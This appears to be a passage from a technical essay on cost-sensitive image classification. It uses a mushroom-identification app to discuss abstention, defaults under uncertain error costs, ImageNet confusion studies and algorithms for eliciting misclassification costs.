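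The smaller group contributes nearly twice as much as the larger one, so designers who rank questions by how often a doubtful photograph turns up will get the order wrong. Ranking only by the value per photograph will also get it wrong. If a pair is confusable on one photograph in a million, the answer may be worth 0.48 on that photograph, but an app with a million photographs a year would gain only 48 cents a year from it.

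A question can also have effects that the formula leaves out. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the example of a question that is polite or commits someone to something, even though its answer changes no decision. Cost questions may have a more useful side effect, since a designer who has to say how bad it is to mistake a person for an animal may wonder whether the classifier makes that mistake and test for it before release.

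### Declining to give a label

So far the app has had to choose between two labels, but it could also abstain, for example by telling the user that it cannot identify the mushroom. Chow described the standard rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the cost-based version given in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the classifier should abstain when every label has a higher expected cost than abstaining.

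Under uniform loss, the rule depends only on the highest posterior probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this version for any number of classes. If abstaining costs a, the classifier abstains when no class has a probability above 1 − a. With a at 0.3, the app would need a probability above 0.70 to name a species. A photograph with a 0.98 probability of field mushroom passes, even though the expected cost of that label is 2 for foragers. A mushroom app therefore has to use the version that accounts for unequal misclassification costs.

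Adding abstention at a cost of 0.3 changes the value of asking about c.

| Probability of a death cap | Without asking | If c = 1 | If c = 100 | Value of the answer | Value with no abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Abstain, 0.30 | Abstain, 0.30 | Abstain, 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | Abstain, 0.30 | Field mushroom, 0.02 | Abstain, 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | Field mushroom, 0.2525 | Field mushroom, 0.005 | Abstain, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
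| 0.001 | Field mushroom, 0.0505 | Field mushroom, 0.001 | Field mushroom, 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 percent, the app abstains whatever c is, so there is no reason to ask. At 2 percent, the answer still lets the app name the mushroom for walkers, but the alternative is now an abstention at 0.30 instead of a false alarm at 0.98, so the answer saves less. Over the year's photographs, its value falls from $1,460 to $280, and a question that costs $1,000 no longer looks worthwhile.

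In the row for 0.5 percent, adding abstention has the opposite effect and makes the answer useful. With only two labels, the risk is too low for the app to choose "death cap" at either value of c. Abstaining is a milder step than raising the alarm, and at c = 100 it is the better choice. The answer can therefore change what the app does, which makes it worth $0.10 per photograph. If 10,000 of the year's photographs have a risk of 0.5 percent, they add $1,000 to the value of the answer, which is again enough to cover the cost of asking. Designers who add abstention to a classifier should recalculate which costs matter, because the old list may include some that no longer matter and omit some that now do.

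The option to abstain limits how much an answer can be worth. Let a be the cost of abstaining, and let every other cost be zero or more. Without asking, the classifier can always abstain, so its lowest expected cost is at most a. The value of the answer is the amount by which it reduces that expected cost, which cannot fall below zero, so the answer is worth at most a on any one photograph.

The same argument applies to questions about more than one cost. Even learning the entire cost matrix, with its millions of entries, cannot be worth more than *a*, the cost of abstaining, per photograph. In a photo album, where a missing label is a minor inconvenience, this limit is so low that few questions are worth asking except about errors that would affect a great many pictures. The limit gives little guidance where abstaining has a high cost, such as in an emergency when no one else is available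 to decide.

An answer's value comes close to the ceiling when only an unlikely but terrible cost keeps the classifier from giving a label. Suppose c is 1 with a probability of 99 percent and 10,000 otherwise. The mean is then about 101, so at a 1 percent risk of error the app abstains, at a cost of 0.30. If it asks, it will almost certainly learn that c is 1, and it can then say "field mushroom" at an expected cost of 0.01. On average, the answer lowers the expected cost from 0.30 to about 0.013, so it is worth about 0.287.

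The proof relies on the designers knowing the cost of abstaining. *MOBA* (2019) calls this a weakness of Chow's approach because costs of every kind are often hard to estimate. The cost of abstaining is only one more number in a table of millions, but the designers need to specify it because it affects every photograph on which the app might abstain. It may also vary between photographs, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* allows for by making it a function of the input.

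The cost of abstaining can depend on the cost the designers are unsure about. If one forager in ten eats the mushroom when the app gives no label, then at c = 100 and a risk of 40 percent, each abstention costs another 0.1 × 0.40 × 100 = 4. This brings its total cost to 4.3, compared with 0.60 for "death cap", so an app for foragers should say "do not eat this" instead of giving no answer. When the cost of abstaining depends on c, the ceiling in the proof is the expected cost of abstaining under present beliefs, which may be high.

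Designers who can't specify the cost of an abstention may find it easier to limit how often the classifier may abstain. Both *MOBA* and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describe methods that minimise cost while keeping abstentions below a set rate. A limit makes sense when the photographs the classifier abstains on go to a specialist who can look at 50 a day. The designers still need to specify the other costs to choose which 50 to send.

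### What to do while the cost is unknown

Answers take time, and many questions will never be worth asking, so the classifier needs a default for when it has no answer. It can act on the mean cost, act on the worst plausible cost, or abstain. These defaults lead to different decisions at a risk of 1.5 percent, where the threshold for c is about 66.

| Default | What the app does | Cost if c = 1 | Cost if c = 100 | Average |
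|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost, two labels only | Says "field mushroom" | 0.015 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| Worst plausible cost, two labels only | Says "death cap" | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Abstention | Gives no label | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Acting on the mean of c gives the lowest average cost of any rule that chooses between the two labels. It is the right default if the designers trust their probabilities for c and can tolerate being wrong. Classifying more photographs doesn't make the rule safer, because c is the same for all of them. On 1,000 photographs, each with a 1.5 percent risk of showing a death cap, the rule will cost about 15 if the users are walkers and 1,500 if they are foragers. Saying "death cap" every time costs 985 in both cases.

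The mean is also easy to get wrong. A designer who thinks in ratios might well give 10 as a typical value between 1 and 100, but the mean is 50.5. At a risk of 5 percent, an app that used 10 would label the mushroom "field mushroom", at a true expected cost of 2.53, when the label "death cap" has an expected cost of 0.95. High values raise the mean even when they are improbable. If the designers allow a 1 percent chance that c is a million, the mean rises to about 10,050, and the app rejects even mushrooms with a risk of one in a thousand.

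The result of averaging also depends on the choice of unit. Multiplying a whole cost matrix by a positive number changes no decision, but multiplying several matrices by different numbers before averaging them can. The designers could have set the cost of a poisoning at 1 in both cases, which makes a false alarm cost 1 for walkers and 0.01 for foragers, or 0.505 on average. At a risk of 2 percent, "field mushroom" then has an expected cost of 0.02 and "death cap" 0.495, so the app outputs "field mushroom". With the false alarm as the unit, it output "death cap", even though the ratio of the two costs in each case was the same. To average the two cases, the designers need a unit that is worth the same in both, such as a dollar. This matters most when the matrices come from people who disagree, since each may have a different unit in mind.

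Some teams can give a range for c but no probabilities. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses a criterion that needs only the range. It calculates the most by which each option's cost could exceed that of the best choice, then selects the option with the smallest maximum. With two labels, this is the same as acting on the midpoint of the range, which is 50.5 here, so a team can use the midpoint without inventing probabilities.

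Acting on the worst plausible cost is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible and the cost of one error is much more uncertain than the cost of the other. In the example, this caution adds an average of 0.23 to the cost per photograph. The added cost grows as the range of plausible costs widens. With a ceiling of 100,000, the app would label any photograph with a risk above 1 in 100,001 "death cap", and users would learn almost nothing from the label. The rule also doesn't help if every cost is equally uncertain, because multiplying the costs of a poisoning and a false alarm by ten leaves every label unchanged.

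Abstaining is the best of the three in the example because it costs only 0.30. The mean-cost rule would also choose it if abstention were among its options. Adding abstention makes the worst-cost rule much more useful. That rule chooses the option with the lowest expected cost at c = 100, and because abstaining is always available, the expected cost on each photograph is at most 0.30 for every plausible c. The mean-cost rule can exceed that limit. At a risk of 0.5 percent, it chooses "field mushroom", which has an expected cost of 0.50 if the users turn out to be foragers.

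For a mushroom app, assuming the worst plausible cost and allowing abstention is the better default until a question about poisoning is answered. The app still names the mushroom when the risk is 0.1 percent, and its cost per photograph is at most 0.30 higher than under the best choice. Using the mean cost is the better default for confusions between edible species, where a wrong guess does little harm and a missing label is often worse.

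A classifier can also give a label and rely on users to correct mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they tested. This approach suits errors that are easy to undo, such as confusing two breeds of dog in a photo album, but not errors whose harm can't be undone by reporting them, such as a poisoning.

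## How many costs are left to ask about?

The number of costs designers need to ask about depends on how widely a classifier's uncertainty is spread across classes. If it might mistake a photograph of a death cap for any of 1,000 species, almost every cost in the table could matter. Studies of large image classifiers show that most of the uncertainty is among similar classes. These studies count errors, or the classes that remain plausible for a photograph, and either count gives a rough idea of how many costs remain. They don't count confusable pairs, which would require a range of plausible costs as well as a classifier.

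### Errors stay within groups but spread over many pairs

In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010), Deng, Berg and colleagues trained four standard methods of the time on half of 9 million ImageNet photographs in 10,184 categories and tested them on the other half. The highest accuracy was 34 percent on 200 random categories and 6.4 percent on all 10,184. With 51 times as many categories, accuracy fell by a factor of about five, while the accuracy of random guessing would have fallen by a factor of 51. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because few of the extra categories are likely to be confused with the correct one. Adding "husky" to the list makes a photograph of a German shepherd harder to classify, but adding "dishrag" does not.

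They also made a confusion matrix for 7,404 categories, ordered by WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings developed for studying language. The errors formed blocks along the diagonal, so most were between categories close together in the hierarchy. The two clearest blocks were animals and artifacts, and each contained smaller blocks.

Neural networks show the same pattern. According to *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), more than 98 percent of their errors on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell inside two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artifacts. Ignoring errors between the blocks would still leave about half the costs to specify. If the blocks contain 400 and 600 classes, roughly ImageNet's split, 519,000 of the 999,000 possible kinds of error lie inside them.

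Smaller groups eliminate more costs. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) uses ten groups, including birds, dogs, fungi and trucks. Its network classified 96.77 percent of bird photographs as some kind of bird. The rest were spread over all nine other groups, from 0.88 percent each for dogs and insects to 0.08 percent for cars.

Within a group, however, the errors are spread over many pairs of classes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that a network with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. They judged 378 of the 676 to be real mistakes. Because a photograph can have several correct labels, these produced 481 confusions between classes. Most of the confused pairs occurred only once or twice, and the two most common occurred five times each. The sample has only about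 20 photographs per class, so a larger one would almost certainly reveal many more pairs.

Vasudevan and colleagues judged 78 percent of the mistakes to be fine-grained, such as confusing one dog breed with another. Another 14 percent were spurious, meaning that the network had probably relied on the surroundings or had predicted something unlike the true object. Designers could list many fine-grained confusions in advance, but few people would think to ask about mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

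Unexpected pairs of classes can include people. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) tracked the confusion matrices of neural networks as they trained on data sets with 100 and 200 classes. Confusion between groups of related classes fell during training, but the matrices also revealed a similarity between flatfish and men, perhaps because anglers pose for photos with their catch. Designers who asked only about classes that look alike would miss this pair, although mistaking a person for an animal is one of the errors that worry Russell most.

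*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to tell a class from its look-alikes than from other classes. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 625 photographs from different ImageNet classes. When the model had to choose between the labelled class and three random ones, it chose wrongly 0.38 percent of the time. When the three alternatives came from the confusion matrix of another network, EVA-02, the error rate was 9.34 percent, about 25 times as high.

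With all 999 rival classes available, the error rate rose to 25.31 percent, so three look-alikes per class do not account for most of the errors. Some of the increase comes from photographs that show several objects, because the full list lets the model name an object other than the labeled one. When Kisel and colleagues scored the same answers against corrected labels, the error rate was 18.68 percent.

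### How many classes are plausible for one photograph

Error counts leave out photographs that a classifier labels correctly but with some uncertainty, even though costs can change those labels too. The conformal prediction set, a list of candidate classes for one input, is a better guide. A team uses photographs with known labels to set a cut-off so that the lists contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent.

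*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) compares several ways of making such lists for ImageNet. At the 95 percent level, the lists averaged about three to four classes for ResNet-152, a well-known older network, and about six to eight across 16 networks. A typical photograph therefore has two to seven plausible classes besides the correct one. These classes tend to be related. On a data set with 100 classes, *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) shortened the average list from 5.79 classes to 3.79 by accounting for the similarity between classes.

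Plants can be much harder to identify. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) describes a classifier for plant photographs that had to list its 380 most probable species for the list to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. When the length of the list could vary from photograph to photograph, it needed fewer than 100 species, still far more than the ImageNet networks needed. Mushrooms may be closer in difficulty to plants than to ImageNet as a whole, because in tests by Deng and colleagues, accuracy on 134 kinds of fungi was less than a third of the accuracy on 200 random categories.

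A 95 percent list can also omit a class that matters. If a photograph has a 2 percent risk of showing a death cap, the list may well leave out "death cap", but if missing one has a cost of 100 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, the app should still reject the mushroom. With two classes, those costs justify rejection at any risk above 1 in 101. The probabilities for a photograph add up to one, so at most 100 species can exceed that level. If the cost of a miss could be as high as 10,000, the same argument allows up to 10,000 species, so it doesn't rule out any in an app with 1,000.

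Each list also describes only one photograph. A class may have three plausible rivals in each photograph, but those rivals can change with the light, the angle or the specimen's age. The number of costs to ask about depends on all the rivals a class has across its photographs.

### Confusions that come from faulty labels

Some apparent confusions are errors in the data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers use for testing. It found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8 percent showed none of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and objects from five other classes. A network that answers "desk" is marked wrong even though it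 has not confused a mouse with a desk.

Some classes also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues treat as equivalent. The cost of confusing them is zero, so designers should merge the classes instead of asking about the pair.

Wildlife labels are particularly unreliable. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) had experts check 13,450 photographs of wild animals and found that 12.3 percent were mislabeled. The error rate was 98 percent in the class "black-footed ferret" and 86 percent in "green lizard". The green lizard result casts doubt on one of the two most frequent confusions that Vasudevan and colleagues found, between green lizards and American chameleons. Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers were not zoologists and relied on the validation photographs to decide what each class covered.

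Such corrections remove only part of some confusions. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) reports a network that confused piers and suspension bridges at rates of 16 percent in one direction and 24 percent in the other. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph that was originally labelled "pier" but is plainly of a suspension bridge. But Kisel and colleagues show another suspension bridge, correctly labelled, that three networks classified as a pier.

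Kisel and colleagues' results on 31,250 relabelled photographs allow an estimate of the effect. EVA-02's answer differed from the original label on 9.87 percent of them. In 57 percent of those cases, the answer counted as correct under the new labels, either because it named something in the photograph or because the photograph showed none of the classes. The share was 41 percent for GPT-4o. Vasudevan and colleagues, using a different network and different reviewers, dismissed 44 percent of apparent mistakes.

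Faulty labels can also hide confusions. The corrections also changed the marking of EVA-02's answers from right to wrong on 5.76 percent of the photographs, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. In later tests by Volkov and colleagues, which left out photographs showing none of the classes, its accuracy went from 91.33 to 91.38 percent. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from 2026, improved from 72.54 to 77.64 percent.

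The test for confusable pairs does not use test labels, but faulty training labels affect it because the classifier learns its probabilities from them. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation photographs that also appear in the ImageNet training data, each under a different label. Of the training labels they could check, 66 percent were also acceptable. A network trained on many such duplicates would learn to divide its probability between two correct answers. Designers should therefore look at some photographs of a pair before asking about its cost, with an expert's help if the classes are species.

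### An illustration of the remaining work

None of these results establishes how many look-alikes a class has, so the following calculation assumes five, meaning five wrong labels whose costs are worth asking about when that class is the true one. That leaves 5,000 ordered pairs for 1,000 classes and 100,000 for 20,000 classes. The table allows 30 seconds per question, because ten would be optimistic.

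| Wrong labels to ask about per class | Costs, 1,000 classes | Hours | Costs, 20,000 classes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 42 | 100,000 | 833 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 167 | 400,000 | 3,333 |
| All of them | 999,000 | 8,325 | 399,980,000 | 3.3 million |

If each class has five look-alikes, one person working eight-hour days could answer the questions for 1,000 classes in about a week and for 20,000 classes in about five months.

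The table includes a row for 20 look-alikes because five may be too few. A results page by ISI, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, shows an early system's answers for 50 photographs of Norwich terriers, one of the breeds in Russell's example. The system identified 16 correctly and gave the other 34 a total of 20 different labels, all dogs or dingoes. The five most common wrong labels made up fewer than half of the errors, and "Norfolk terrier" accounted for only two. Today's classifiers make far fewer mistakes, but they may still occasionally confuse a class with many others.

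The number of look-alikes per class may also grow with the number of classes, because new species fall between existing ones in appearance. With five look-alikes per class, the designers could skip 99.5 percent of the questions for 1,000 classes and 99.97 percent for 20,000, but the expected-cost rule would still need a value for every cost.

### Sharing costs across groups

Designers can fill in the skipped costs, and shorten the list of questions, by letting many pairs share one cost. If g(i) is the group that class i belongs to, the simplest version is

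C(i,j) = B(g(i), g(j)) for i ≠ j

where B is a small table of costs between groups. Twenty groups give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of groups, plus 20 costs for confusions within a group. At 30 seconds each, the 380 questions take just over three hours, whether there are 1,000 classes or 20,000. Russell's question about mistaking a person for an animal is of this kind. Group costs also cover scattered errors such as the flatfish and the man, which no list of look-alikes would include.

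The mushroom app shows what grouping can lose. The death cap and the field mushroom are both fungi, so they would share a single within-group cost, even though they have the most unequal costs in the app's table. Any single figure would make the loss uniform among the three species. For the earlier photograph with a 2 percent risk of a death cap, the app would again answer "field mushroom". The true expected cost of that answer is about 20 times that of answering "death cap".

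A class hierarchy can supply costs without any questions, but it has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues set the cost of an error at the height in WordNet of the lowest category that contains both classes. Calling a sailboat an aircraft costs 6, and calling a whipsnake a sundial costs 16. Choosing labels by expected cost lowered the average cost for all four methods, and the whipsnake was labelled a "ribbon snake" instead, at a cost of 3. By this measure, though, calling a death cap a field mushroom is a much less serious error than calling it a sundial. For a forager it is the more serious error, because they might eat the death cap.

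The hierarchy is more useful as a prior, a starting estimate that answers can correct. Each answer then says something about the other pairs in its group. How much it says depends on how similar the group's costs are. Measure costs in powers of ten, and let t be the standard deviation of the designers' uncertainty about the group's typical cost and s the standard deviation of individual costs around it. If both follow normal distributions, the variance of an unanswered cost after n exact answers is

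s² + 1 / (1/t² + n/s²)

Suppose the typical cost is uncertain by a factor of 10 (t = 1). If individual costs vary by a factor of only 1.26 (s = 0.1), five answers reduce the uncertainty about each remaining pair's cost from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.3. If they vary by a factor of 100 (s = 2), five answers reduce it only from a factor of 172 to a factor of 128. A few questions may therefore be enough for a group of dog breeds but not for one that mixes edible and deadly mushrooms.

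Designers can look for such groups by asking which confusion within each group would be the worst. If every true cost lies within D of the shared figure, each expected cost is wrong by at most D, and the chosen label's expected cost is at most 2D higher than the best label's. When D is large, designers should split the group.

The best way to split the classes is by consequences, which may have little to do with appearance. Most of the harm in a mushroom app depends on whether someone eats a mushroom because of its label and on what happens if they do. With five levels of toxicity, the designers need to specify at most 25 costs. An expert also has to assign each species to a level, which means looking up facts about mushrooms instead of judging how bad each error would be. At 30 seconds a species, this takes about eight hours for 1,000 species.

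Photo albums are harder to divide this way. A single cost for labelling a person as an animal would apply equally to "gorilla" and "zebra", but "gorilla" repeats a long-standing racist insult when the person is Black. The cost of that error depends on who is in the photograph as well as on the two labels, so the designers would have to divide the class "person" and give the error a separate entry.

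## How do algorithms choose which costs to ask about?

The designers of a system with 1,000 classes have 5,000 costs to ask about even if each class has only five look-alikes, and many of the answers will turn out not to matter. For example, once they know that a poisoning is at least 20,000 times as bad as mixing up two edible species, they may never need the exact cost of a false alarm. An algorithm can skip such questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Researchers have developed such algorithms for training classifiers with few questions, for choosing how to score a classifier, and for advising people on decisions.

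### Asking only about labels that could still be best

*Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called COAL (Cost Overlapped Active Learning). COAL learns to predict the cost of each label for a photograph, and chooses the label with the lowest predicted cost. It goes through the training photographs one at a time, and can query a person for the costs of one or more labels on each.

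For each label, COAL keeps every prediction function that fits the past answers nearly as well as the best one. The lowest and highest costs that these functions predict for a new photograph give the label's range. COAL requests a label's cost only if the range is wide and the label is one of at least two that could still be the best. A label could still be the best if no other label's highest predicted cost is below its own lowest. A range is wide if it exceeds 1/√i, where i is the number of photographs so far.

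Suppose COAL has reached its hundredth photograph, so the limit is 0.1, and has these ranges on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Label | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Does COAL ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Horse mushroom | 0.20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Death cap | 0.50 | 0.95 | No |

No answer about "death cap" could make it the best label, because its lowest possible cost is 0.50 and "field mushroom" costs at most 0.30. But "death cap" has the widest range, so a method that always queried the most uncertain cost would start there.

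Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that COAL learns to choose labels well if one of its available functions predicts the expected costs exactly. The number of questions it avoids depends on the margin, which is the gap in expected cost between the best label and the next best. If the margin is at least some fixed amount on every photograph, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of photographs. For a passive learner, which asks about every label on every photograph, it grows in direct proportion. Without a minimum margin, COAL may avoid very few questions. The photographs that make a pair of labels confusable usually have small margins, so the guarantee is weakest for the photographs designers most need to ask about.

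The experiments used two sets of ImageNet photographs, with 20 and 40 classes, and a collection of Reuters news articles with 103 topics. The cost of an error was the distance in a hierarchy between the predicted class and the correct one, and a program answered the questions about costs. COAL matched the passive learner's test cost with 8 to 32 times fewer questions. On the 40-class photographs and the news articles, it reached a lower test cost with 16 times fewer questions.

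Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested two simpler rules. One queried either all the labels on a photograph or none, and the other queried any label with a wide range, even if it could not be the best. Neither did much better than passive learning on the 40-class photographs, so the saving seems to depend on applying both of COAL's conditions to each label separately.

These figures probably overstate what a team would save in practice. The researchers chose each method's learning rate by comparing test results over 100 random orderings of the data, which a team paying for every answer could not do. On the news articles, COAL also queried costs at about the same rate as the passive learner for the first 256,000 queries, because new words kept appearing.

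Counting queries favors COAL. Each query is for the cost of one label on one photograph, never for an entry C(i,j) of the cost matrix, and the person answering has to know what the photograph shows. In the ImageNet experiments, the true class determined the costs, so asking once what the photograph showed would have revealed all 40. The number of photographs on which COAL queried any cost is therefore a fairer measure of effort, and COAL needed 2 to 16 times fewer photographs than the passive learner.

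COAL's predictions also combine the probabilities of the classes with the costs of the errors. COAL has no cost table, so if the designers of the mushroom app revise the cost of a poisoning, they can't just change one cell, and the answers COAL has already collected are out of date. COAL is a better fit when no single table would be right, for example when the harm of a label depends on who is in the photograph.

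### Comparing whole classifiers

In metric elicitation, people compare classifiers. A metric is the score by which a team judges a classifier, such as its accuracy or total cost. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method because people are often inaccurate when they give absolute ratings. Its example is a doctor who cannot say exactly how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, but can say which of two classifiers she prefers after seeing their results.

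The basic method assumes that the person's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the confusion matrix, so a thousand errors of one kind are a thousand times as bad as one, as in the expected-cost rule. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to scores that depend on the squares and products of error rates.

With two classes, the search has to find only one ratio, between the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose missing a death cap costs c and a false alarm costs 1, and let m be c/(1 + c), the share of the total weight on missed death caps. The best classifier for a given m labels a mushroom a death cap whenever the risk that it is one is at least 1 − m. Hiranandani and colleagues express the ratio as an angle, but the search works the same way.

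The algorithm starts with five classifiers, for m equal to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They label a mushroom a death cap when the risk is at least 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent, respectively. The person makes four comparisons, each between one classifier and the next. If the risks in the photographs are spread continuously between 0 and 100 percent, every change of threshold changes the results, and the person's score rises until m reaches the true value and then falls. The true value must therefore lie in an interval next to the preferred classifier's m, so the algorithm can discard half of the range. It then builds five new classifiers in the remaining half and repeats the process.

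Seven rounds, or 28 comparisons, narrow m to a range less than 0.01 wide. Each further halving takes four more comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on comparing classifiers can improve on this rate of growth, and that their method tolerates some mistaken answers.

But when one error is far worse than the other, a narrow range for m can still leave a wide range for c. Suppose the true value of c is 10,000. After 28 comparisons, the search has narrowed m to between 0.992 and 1, and it returns the midpoint, which corresponds to a c of 255. The app would then accept mushrooms with a risk of up to 0.39 percent, when it should reject any with a risk above 0.01 percent. The search needs 48 comparisons to get within 20 percent of the true c.

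*Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues) extends the method to any number of classes. Once the unit is fixed, k classes leave k² − k − 1 unknown angles. The algorithm searches for one angle at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until the results settle. Each halving again takes four comparisons. Eight halvings are enough for a precision of 0.01 on each angle, so one pass takes 32 comparisons per angle.

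| Costs in the search | Number of costs | Comparisons in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every error among three mushrooms | 6 | 160 |
| 1,000 classes, five look-alikes each | 5,000 | 159,968 |
| 20,000 classes, five look-alikes each | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 classes, every error | 999,000 | 32 million |
| 20,000 classes, every error | 399,980,000 | 12.8 billion |

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of unknown costs. If the designers can drop 99.5 percent of the costs because no plausible value would change a label, the number of comparisons falls by the same percentage. The remaining 5,000 costs would still require 160,000 comparisons, which would take one person about 1,300 hours at 30 seconds each. Asking for those costs directly would take about 42 hours at the same pace, because each answer is a number, while a comparison shows only which of two classifiers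 is better.

The comparisons themselves become hard to make with many classes. The binary search needs every trade-off to have its own best classifier, a condition that can fail with several classes, so Hiranandani and colleagues restrict the search to a sphere of confusion matrices centred on the one for random guessing. The sphere has to be small enough that no cell of any matrix on it is negative. With 1,000 equally common classes, random guessing puts only one photograph in a million in each cell, so the sphere's radius is at most one in a million. Two classifiers on the sphere therefore differ by at most two photographs per million in any cell, and neither labels more than about 0.2 percent of photographs correctly. It is hard to see how anyone could prefer one to the other. The problem is much milder with three classes, since the classifiers can be right up to about 60 percent of the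 time.

Designers can use a shorter search if they care only about how often the classifier gets each class right. This search needs k − 1 ratios, or about 28,000 comparisons for 1,000 classes. But it gives every error with the same true class the same cost, so calling a death cap a field mushroom would have the same cost as calling it another deadly species. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) likewise recommends assuming a sparse metric, one with few weights to learn, when there are many classes.

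The evidence for the multiclass method is mostly theoretical. One reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2019) called the experiments weak and asked the researchers to compare the method's questions with randomly chosen ones.

### Asking until the decision is settled

Metric elicitation stops when its cost estimates are precise enough. Methods from research on decision-making stop when more answers would hardly improve the decision, which can happen much sooner. They represent a person's preferences as utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, rather than as costs, which measure how bad it is.

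*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an algorithm that starts with a probability distribution over a person's utilities, estimated from other people's utilities. The algorithm finds the decision that is best on average under this distribution. It then draws many sets of utilities from the distribution and calculates how much worse this decision is, on average, than the best decision for each set. If this expected loss is below a threshold, the algorithm stops and recommends the decision. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats.

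Each question asks whether the utility of some outcome is above or below a number between 0 and 1. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities are independent, the most valuable number to ask about is always a point at which two strategies tie. For a single photograph, this point corresponds to the switching value of a cost. The designers therefore need to consider only the numbers at which the best decision changes.

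The researchers tested the algorithm on prenatal diagnosis. A pregnant woman can choose between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or have neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. She may then have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. The model had 108 possible outcomes, and the researchers had the utilities of 51 women from an earlier study. They estimated the distribution of utilities from four-fifths of the women and used the recorded utilities of the rest to simulate answers to the algorithm's questions.

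With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the algorithm asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. Its recommendation fell short of the best one by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average shortfall was at most 0.015. It never asked more than 16 questions. A few answers were enough because most of the 108 utilities had little effect on which test was best for a particular woman.

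One person can get a bad recommendation even when the average loss is low. With the looser threshold, the largest loss was 0.28. The stopping rule limits the average loss over the utilities that the algorithm treats as plausible, so it gives little protection to someone with unusual preferences.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, describes an algorithm that asks questions until some decision's maximum regret is acceptably low, then recommends that decision. A decision's maximum regret is the most by which it could fall short of the best one, given the answers so far. The recommended decision is guaranteed to fall short by no more than this amount, but only if each utility's true value is inside its assumed range. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu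 and colleagues, applies the same criterion to products that users can configure in many ways.

Suppose the mushroom app gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a field mushroom, 0.099 of showing a horse mushroom and 0.001 of showing a death cap. Confusing the two edible species costs 1. The designers think a poisoning costs between 1,000 and 100,000, whichever edible label causes it, and a false alarm costs between 5 and 20. The table shows how the recommendation changes with their answers about the cost of a poisoning.

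| Known about a poisoning's cost | Expected cost of "field mushroom" | Expected cost of "death cap" | Recommended label | Its maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1,000 and 100,000 | 1.1 to 100.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 | Death cap | 18.9 |
| Above 20,000 | 20.1 to 100.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 | Death cap | 0 |
| At most 20,000 | 1.1 to 20.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 | Field mushroom | 15.1 |
| At most 5,000 | 1.1 to 5.1 | 5.0 to 20.0 | Field mushroom | 0.1 |

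If the designers say that a poisoning costs more than 20,000, one question settles the label. A poisoning could still cost 25,000 or 90,000, and a false alarm 5 or 20, but no combination of those values would make "field mushroom" the better label. If they say that a poisoning costs at most 20,000, the app needs to ask another question.

The table leaves out "horse mushroom" because its expected cost is always 0.8 higher than that of "field mushroom". Both labels carry the same risk of poisoning, so the unknown cost raises their expected costs equally. Minimax regret accounts for this because it compares labels under the same set of costs. A rule like COAL's would keep "horse mushroom" as a candidate because it calculates each label's cost range separately, and the two ranges overlap.

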